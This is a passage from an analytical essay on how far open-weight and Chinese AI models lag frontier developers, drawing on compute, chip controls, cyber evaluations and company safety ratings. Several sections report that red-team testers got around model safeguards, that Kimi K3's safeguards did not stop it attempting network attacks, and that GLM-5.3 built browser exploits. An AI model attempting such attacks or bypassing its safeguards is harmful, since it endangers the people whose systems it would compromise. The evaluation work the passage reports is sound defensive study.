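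Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 score within a point of each other, and their 90% intervals overlap almost completely, but DeepSeek used roughly 120 times less compute. Its model came out less than five months after Grok 4, too soon for the access effect to explain much of the difference. If algorithms halve the compute required every nine months, they would cut it by a factor of about 1.4 over that period. Even a tenfold improvement every year would cut it by a factor of only 2.5.

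Some of the gap may be an error, since Epoch marks the Grok 4 figure as speculative. If the true number were ten times lower, DeepSeek would have used 12 times less compute than xAI, not 120 times less. xAI may also have used its compute inefficiently. DeepSeek may have raised its score by training on stronger models' outputs or by aiming at the benchmarks, and the score would then overstate how cheaply a company can develop such a model from scratch.

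GPT-5 is probably a fairer comparison, although its compute figure is speculative too. It used about 16 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3.2 and scored 3.5 points higher, a lead equal to about three months of progress at the recent rate. It also beat Grok 4 with less than a seventh of the compute, so training compute was also a poor guide to which model was better among rich American companies.

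The comparison with GPT-4 depends least on uncertain estimates. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 20 points higher. Any secrets the leading firms kept between 2023 and 2025 did not stop others from finding algorithms good enough to produce that result.

Cottier and colleagues forecast the cost of the largest training runs reasonably well. At GPT-4's cost per operation, Grok 4's run would have cost about $950 million. Two more years of hardware improvement lower that estimate to more than $400 million, and their trend gives about $300 million for that date. But a developer turned out not to need one of the largest runs to get close to the frontier.

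### Why the leaders still spend so much

In December 2026, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, disclosed that it had needed less training compute than outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the count includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Another commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" allows for exceptions, and the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

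Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than larger training runs have. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the post, gives some of the evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 130 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 137 on the index, while o3 scored 149. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of both differences.

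According to the same account, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. A run of that size would cost about $190 million at GPT-4's cost per operation, and less on newer chips.

Josh You of Epoch AI found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. One run of 10²⁶ operations would cost less than 2% of that quarter's spending. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year, and Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

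Much of the money pays for research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning all consume so much of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the relationship with a simple model, in which L is research labour and C is the compute available for research:

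rate of software progress ∝ L⁰·⁵⁵ × C⁰·⁴⁵

Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is of little use without ideas to test. In this model, a developer with the same staff as the leader but a tenth of its research compute would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. To keep up, it would need 6.6 times as much labour. The exponents that weight compute and labour are guesses, but the model shows how a company could afford the final training run and still be unable to lead.

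Compute may become more important as AI does more of the research. Labour in the model can be human or artificial, and AI researchers run on chips. If AI did all the work, both L and C would depend on compute. A developer with a tenth of the total compute would progress at a tenth of the speed, unless its AI researchers were better or needed less compute to run.

Large developers may also get more out of each discovery. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only part of the model for each piece of text, cuts the computation needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. A university laboratory that tested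 the idea in a small run might therefore see no reason to pursue it. This is less of an obstacle for the stronger followers. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek-V3.2's training run used close to 10²⁵ operations.

The rest of the compute goes mainly to serving customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the world's capacity to run models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about tenfold. A company that cannot get enough chips has to turn customers away, which leaves it less revenue to pay for the next model. The shortage protects the leaders' commercial position, but it does less to limit who can build or run a dangerous model. A developer does not need millions of customers to build a model that can help someone make a weapon, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model supplies their own hardware.

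### Chip controls

How much compute Chinese developers can get depends on American law as well as money. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, and Anthropic argues that these controls help preserve a substantial American lead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Anthropic makes a security argument for the controls, but it also has a commercial interest in them because it competes with Chinese developers.

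US export controls have not kept Chinese companies from building strong models. Nvidia designed the H800 chips used to train DeepSeek-V3 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips to comply with the 2022 rules. The US government banned their sale to China a year later, but Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

A new American rule restricts that route too. Since November 19, advanced AI chips have required a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such data centres completely, according to unnamed sources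 cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The frontier has recently advanced by 14 ECI points a year, so an extra six months between releases would leave Moonshot about seven points further behind when each new model arrived. That would seriously handicap a company trying to lead, but it would only delay Moonshot in reaching any given level of capability. The estimate assumes a complete loss of access, and it is too early to know how many licences the government will grant or how well it can enforce the rule.

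### Different barriers to leading and following

The need for compute remains a high barrier to leading in AI. Epoch AI lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) as the five developers with the most compute in late 2025. They include all three companies that have clearly led the public frontier. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their rated speed, that many chips could perform as many operations in under two hours as DeepSeek-V3.2's whole training run required. No company with a budget like DeepSeek's has taken the lead, and the growing cost of research makes it less likely that one will.

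Computing costs limit which firms can compete for the lead, but they do not determine which firm wins or how careful it will be. Meta and xAI have had plenty of compute without clearly leading. Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI in 2025, and it still took the record in 2026.

Catching up to an earlier frontier model is much easier than leading. Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, has a general score of 143.4 in Epoch's spring 2026 data. By then, at least nine developers had a model with a higher score: the five with the most compute, plus Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. A general score doesn't show that these models are all equally dangerous in biology, but clearly more than the original few developers had reached roughly that level within a year.

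These followers still need capable staff and money for experiments, which puts the task beyond most start-ups, but they can manage on a much smaller budget than a leader's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in total in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute (summarised in the blog Awesome Capital, 2026). Two Chinese developers in the same comparison, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent far less. The leaders have also not bought up all the hardware, since Epoch thinks most of the world's AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI.

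Laws that use training compute to identify dangerous models could miss many of the developers that trail the leading firms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has been asking for a lower threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 would fall below even the lower threshold.

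The first premise therefore holds only for the developers who reach a new level of capability first. This rules out the strongest version of the objection, that only a few careful companies will ever reach that level. A weaker version, that careful companies will reach it first, still stands, but how much protection their lead offers depends on how long the others take to catch up.

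## How quickly other developers and open-weight models catch up

Followers can match an earlier frontier model for a small fraction of what the leaders spend. Their speed matters to the objection because a careful leader's head start gives everyone else time to study a new danger before a less careful developer can reproduce it. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the frontier. The range is wide mainly because researchers measure different things.

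### Lag in time and gap in score

The lag is the time between the first model to reach a given score and a later developer's model reaching it. The gap is the difference, on a single day, between that developer's score and the best score so far. If a model comes out on day t with score s, and the first model to score at least s came out on day t₀, then

lag = t − t₀

gap = (best score on day t) − s

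If the record rose at a steady rate, the lag in months could be calculated from the gap in points, and vice versa. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag would equal a gap of 7 points. But the record rises in jumps. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it was only 0.6 points below the record, but OpenAI's o3 had reached Grok 4's score 2.8 months earlier, and the record had barely risen since. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, 2026, one day before DeepSeek V4 Pro came out. That release widened DeepSeek's gap from 9.3 points to 12.5 but left its lag at 8.5 months.

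The time lag matters more for how long defenders have to prepare, and the capability gap matters more for whether the leaders' stronger models can contain harm from weaker ones.

The lag also grows between releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a long-run index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with earlier closed models. The Kimi model was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. By December 3 it was still the best open-weight model but was 93 days behind. An estimate based only on release days will therefore be lower than an average over the whole year.

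### How long GPT-3 and GPT-4 stood alone

How quickly other developers caught up with GPT-3 depends on whether private models count. DeepMind had a clearly better model, Gopher, a little over six months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but didn't disclose it for about another year. Researchers could first download a model of similar size and ability in May 2022, when Meta shared OPT-175B.

GPT-4 kept its lead for longer. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, the first model from another company to match it was Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, released 11.6 months after GPT-4. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro followed at 14 months. The first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 16.3 months.

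By another measure, Llama 3.1-405B was only one month behind the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic had improved on GPT-4 so slowly that Meta's model came out just one point below the record, and the first model to reach its score was a month old. Open-weight developers had still taken 16 months to reach a particular milestone. For a dangerous capability, that longer delay matters more, because it measures how long only the leading developers had it.

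Followers have reached later milestones faster. OpenAI and Google DeepMind set ten overall records between September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and February 2026. Open-weight models took 3.8 to 9.4 months to match each one, and 6.7 months on average. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-mini after 4.3 months, and Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to match o3, after 9.4 months. No open-weight model had matched GPT-5.4 Pro's March 2026 record when Epoch compiled the scores almost six months later.

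### Lags by developer

The table uses Epoch's September 2026 scores and measures each model's lag from the release of the first model that scored at least as high. The last column shows how far each model was below the record that stood on its release day.

| Release | Model | Developer | ECI | First to score as high | Lag (months) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1.0 |
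| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 146.9 | o3 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| April 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral AI | 142.5 | o1 | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| June 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 143.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.1 | 18.6 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 10.5 |
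| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| August 2026 | Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 156.4 | GPT-5.4 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 5.9 | 7.3 |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 | xAI | 156.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google DeepMind | 157.1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| August 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, new version | DeepSeek | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 | 7.3 |

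In July and August 2026, six developers released models that were between four and a little over six months behind the frontier. Three of them, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are Chinese companies with restricted access to advanced chips. The other three, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are among the five developers with the most compute, but their models were no closer to the frontier than the Chinese models.

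Google DeepMind's place in this group is surprising because it is one of the three companies that have clearly held the record. Its best public model that summer scored slightly below Moonshot's. It recovered in October with Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch AI says tied with Claude Fable 5.1, a model released about six weeks earlier. A developer can therefore fall half a year behind and nearly catch up with one release.

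Nvidia, which sells most of the chips the others use, and the French company Mistral were both more than a year behind, so expertise and money evidently don't keep every developer near the frontier.

Small differences in score can change the lags a lot. If Muse Spark 1.2 had scored 0.1 points lower, GPT-5.2 Pro would have been the first model to match it, and the lag would have been 7.8 months instead of 5.9. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score has a 90% interval of 147.5 to 151.2. At the lower end, it would be more than ten months behind, and at the upper end, about five.

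### Why the published estimates disagree

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The two results differ because they come from different tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% in CAISI's evaluation and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%. The spread was similar on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

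This pattern extends well beyond one model. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong from spring 2026, examined 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open-weight model did. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public benchmarks because open-weight developers train more heavily towards public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data.

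Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised its models' scores. But these problems would have to be large to explain a difference of about four months, so the private figures are probably more accurate.

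The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3.5 months since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and published the figure as about three months. The average gap was 7 points. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points since January. In both estimates, an open-weight model has caught up once its score is no longer significantly lower than the older model's. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the May figure rose from four months to six. The six-month figure also fits the gap better, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at the recent rate.

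Comparing countries gives a longer lag than comparing open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For this comparison, Epoch counted a model as equal if it scored within one point of the other. For older models such as GPT-4, whose score has an interval about nine points wide, that is a stricter test than statistical significance. The comparison also leaves out Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which had nearly closed the gap for open-weight models in 2024.

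The 14-month maximum is the time Chinese developers took to match GPT-4. That figure depends on the one-point allowance and the version of the data. In the September 2026 scores, the first Chinese model to score at least as high as GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released 18 months after GPT-4.

### Cyberattack skills lag further behind

A follower's model that scores close to the leader's on general tests may be much weaker at a dangerous skill such as hacking. CAISI found this in late 2025 with Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8%. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

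The gap also depends on the length of the attack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack against a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

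DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models for cyberattack even when new. UK AISI considers the attack simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The institute also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

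The most detailed comparison concerns Kimi K3, which was 4.4 months behind on Epoch's general index when Moonshot released it in July 2026. The British and American institutes tested it together on ExploitBench (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns credit for intermediate steps such as crashing the program or gaining control of its memory. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

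Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was larger at the top level, arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the leading American models achieved on an average of 20.

The institutes also tested models on a 32-step network attack that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been the first to complete, in April. With the same limit on how much text each model could process, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

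An open-weight developer had therefore matched the first completion of this attack about three months later, but its model was still far less reliable. A single success matters because an attacker can run the model repeatedly. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying during the tests.

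Real attacks would be harder in some ways, since the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The evaluation was also preliminary because Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests the institutes could run. The institutes turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the comparison doesn't show how much an ordinary customer could get from those models.

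By October, the strongest open-weight model for cyberattack was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* rated it as capable as the best closed models of early spring. On a separate cyber index, Epoch AI gives it 160, between GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. Mythos Preview scored 165, so open-weight developers still had not matched it six months after Anthropic announced it. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

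A model six or seven months behind the most capable ones can still seriously help an attacker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and would have required only one click from the victim.

There is much less evidence about biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, so there is little reason to assume that the longer lag in cyberattack extends to biological weapons.

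### What helps followers catch up

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which a leading company finds a new method and moves ahead, then others work out what it did, reproduce it in their own models and close most of the gap. They may learn about the method from published research, the leader's product or its former employees.

The first reasoning models show how published research can help other developers catch up. By mid-2024, before OpenAI released o1-preview, every major laboratory was publishing work on letting models compute for longer before answering, according to Cloutier and colleagues. OpenAI's own publications and hiring had also hinted at its direction. DeepSeek released R1, which scored higher on Epoch's index, 4.3 months after o1-preview. Open-weight developers took 16 months to match GPT-4, whose methods OpenAI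 had kept secret. The comparison fits the idea that open research speeds up followers but doesn't prove it, because matching GPT-4 also required a much larger training run than most open-weight developers had attempted.

Distillation lets a developer learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival built it. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It pays only for the queries, even though the rival may have spent heavily on trial and error before its model could give those answers.

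Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which US export controls cover. The Decoder's article includes no reply from Moonshot, and it suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's uneven results. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a company copying Fable's answers would collect many examples of ordinary programming but few of cyberattacks.

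If so, safeguards on a closed model stop its own customers from misusing it and also keep some of its most dangerous skills out of the models that rivals train on its answers.

But the test results are weak evidence for the accusation. Kimi K2 Thinking had the same uneven profile in November 2025, seven months before Anthropic released Fable 5. Moonshot could have produced that profile by copying earlier models, but it could also reflect the difficulty of long attacks, which GLM-5.2 struggled with too. The timing also casts doubt on how much Fable contributed. Fable 5 came out only five weeks before Kimi K3, which might have been enough time for a final round of training but not for most of the model's development.

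Researchers also take their experience with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the first company to match GPT-4. Former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded Mistral, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines' best model in the September 2026 data was about nine months behind when it came out, and Mistral's was more than 16 months behind. Experienced staff can evidently help a new company enter the field, but they do not guarantee it will stay close to the leaders.

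### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that in each new era of AI, open-weight models take half as long to catch up as in the previous one. For reasoning models, they measure a gap of 8.5 months between o1-preview and an updated DeepSeek-R1. For agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, they measure gaps of 4.8 months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.6, and six months between GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.2.

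This trend depends on very few cases and on the choice of tests. On Epoch's index, the original R1 was already ahead of o1-preview after 4.3 months, so by that measure the later lags would show no improvement. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they preferred Fable for their daily work.

Dborin (2026) showed in *Prediction* how easily a trend line can mislead. Open-weight models' lag on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. But their average lag across 18 of the company's benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout. On December 3, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was three months behind on the company's long-run index, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was almost six months behind.

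Other evidence on whether the lag is shrinking is also mixed. UK AISI found a shorter lag on cyber tasks in 2026 than in 2025, while *How far behind are open models* found that the general lag had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Epoch's estimate rose from three months to four, but that change is too small to settle the question, especially since the two estimates averaged the lag in different ways. The safest conclusion is that the best open-weight models have stayed roughly half a year behind since early 2025, sometimes coming closer just after a strong release.

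All these figures compare public releases, so they leave out the months when only the developer has the model. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training, open-weight developers needed almost two years to match it. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it had the model for 114 days before it released Fable 5. That time helps the developer study its model, but outside defenders benefit only if the developer gives them access or tells them what it has found.

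## What outside ratings of safety practice show, and how they track capability

A leader's head start is most useful if the leader is careful with it, and the objection's second premise is that the leading developers are more careful than the rest. Several outside groups have rated AI companies on their safety practices, mostly putting Anthropic and OpenAI at the top. The broadest rating ranked nine companies in nearly the same order as their capability in June 2026. But that match comes mainly from the top three companies, and among the other six it nearly disappeared within ten weeks.

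### Promises, disclosure and conduct

How likely a developer is to cause a disaster depends on what its models can do and how carefully it handles them. Carefulness here means how much a developer's testing, security, safeguards and delayed releases reduce the risk its models would otherwise pose. A company with weak models can be careless and still pose little risk for now.

Outsiders can see what a company promises, for example in its safety framework, and what it discloses, such as test results published with a new model. They see much less of what it does. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that ratings can therefore be too low for a company with strong internal practices but little public documentation, and too high for one with detailed commitments but poor follow-through. As an example of poor follow-through,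 they cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public report on a model's testing) despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

Researchers can observe some conduct directly by testing released models. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, two of them image generators. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 performed well throughout, while the others did well on some kinds of test and worse on others. But every model was highly vulnerable when testers deliberately tried to get around its safeguards, and in the worst cases fewer than 6% of responses were safe. GPT-5.2's results are some evidence that a leading developer takes more care, but the comparison included no Claude model. Such tests also can't show how well a company guards its models' parameters or whether it would delay a profitable release.

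### How the AI Safety Index works

The broadest rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The fourth edition of its index, from July 2026, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators) includes tests for dangerous capabilities and access for independent testers before release.
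- Current Harms (9) includes results on public safety benchmarks, serious incidents, privacy and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (4) covers how a company's published rules identify, measure, treat and govern risks.
- Existential Safety (4) covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (4) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
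- Information Sharing (10) includes technical disclosure, voluntary commitments, incident reports and lobbying on AI laws.

The institute's staff gathered public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to June 3, 2026, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven experts in machine learning and AI governance then graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew best. They could give more weight to the indicators they thought mattered most. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The four indicators for existential safety therefore count for as much in total as the ten for information sharing.

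| Company | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
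| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The largest gap between adjacent companies in this table separates Google DeepMind from Meta. The top three companies also all have better grades than the other six in every domain, so they would be the top three however the institute weighted the domains.

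The order below them is less certain. Z.ai is only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba. xAI's grades are better than either company's for its framework and risk assessment, but much worse for current harms. Reviewers who gave more weight to frameworks could reasonably have ranked it higher.

### How far other raters agree

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored only the text of safety frameworks. They covered the twelve companies that METR listed as having published such a framework. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A firm commitment earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something. The median score was 18%.

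In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept eight pledges they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting their parameters. They broke the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each indicator, a company got a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024. OpenAI earned 25 of the 30 points.

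| Company | AI Safety Index (July 2026) | Stelling and colleagues: frameworks | Wang and colleagues: White House pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 80.0% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 83.3% |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 76.7% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 66.7% |
| Microsoft | not rated | 18% | 73.3% |
| Amazon | not rated | 18% | 66.7% |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | not rated |
| Nvidia | not rated | 16% | 50.0% |

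Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three ratings. xAI scores badly in both of the ratings that include it. The raters disagree most about Google DeepMind and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes in more detail how its models might cause a catastrophe and relies less on discretionary wording. They report that another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Broader ratings such as AI Lab Watch's also count safety research and published test results, which help Google DeepMind.

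A rating of general openness gives a very different order. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information, including training data, energy use and customers. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs. All three sell mainly to businesses, and none is near the frontier. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba formed a middle group with an average of 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. This is weak evidence against the second premise, because a company that publishes its energy use is not necessarily more careful with dangerous capabilities, but it does show that getting ahead doesn't by itself make a company open.

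The raters also share evidence and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among raters who had worked separately. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to prepare material on frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's records to assess safety research. Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on an earlier edition of the transparency index, and two of them co-wrote the 2025 edition.

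### Comparing care with capability

The AI Safety Index and the ECI use different units, but both can put the same companies in order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two such orders match. For each company, d is the difference between its rank on one list and its rank on the other. With n companies and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. The result is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It averages 0 if they are unrelated. Squaring makes one large disagreement count for more than several small ones.

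The table uses the best model each company had released by June 3, 2026, when the institute stopped collecting evidence. The scores come from Epoch AI's September data.

| Company | Safety rank | Best model | ECI | Capability rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 3 | 0 |
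| Meta | 4 | Muse Spark | 152.6 | 5 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 5 | GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 7 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 6 | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 7 | Grok 4.20 | 152.1 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.2 | 8 | 0 |
| Mistral | 9 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 9 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (9 × 80) = 0.90

In June, the companies with better safety ratings were clearly the more capable ones. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match this closely only about once in a thousand times.

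Much of that result arises because the same three companies lead both lists. If the top three were randomly shuffled among themselves, and the other six among themselves, ρ would still average about 0.68. Among the other six alone, ρ is 0.71. A random ordering of six companies would give a ρ at least that high about 7% of the time, so this part of the evidence is only suggestive.

### How quickly the match changes

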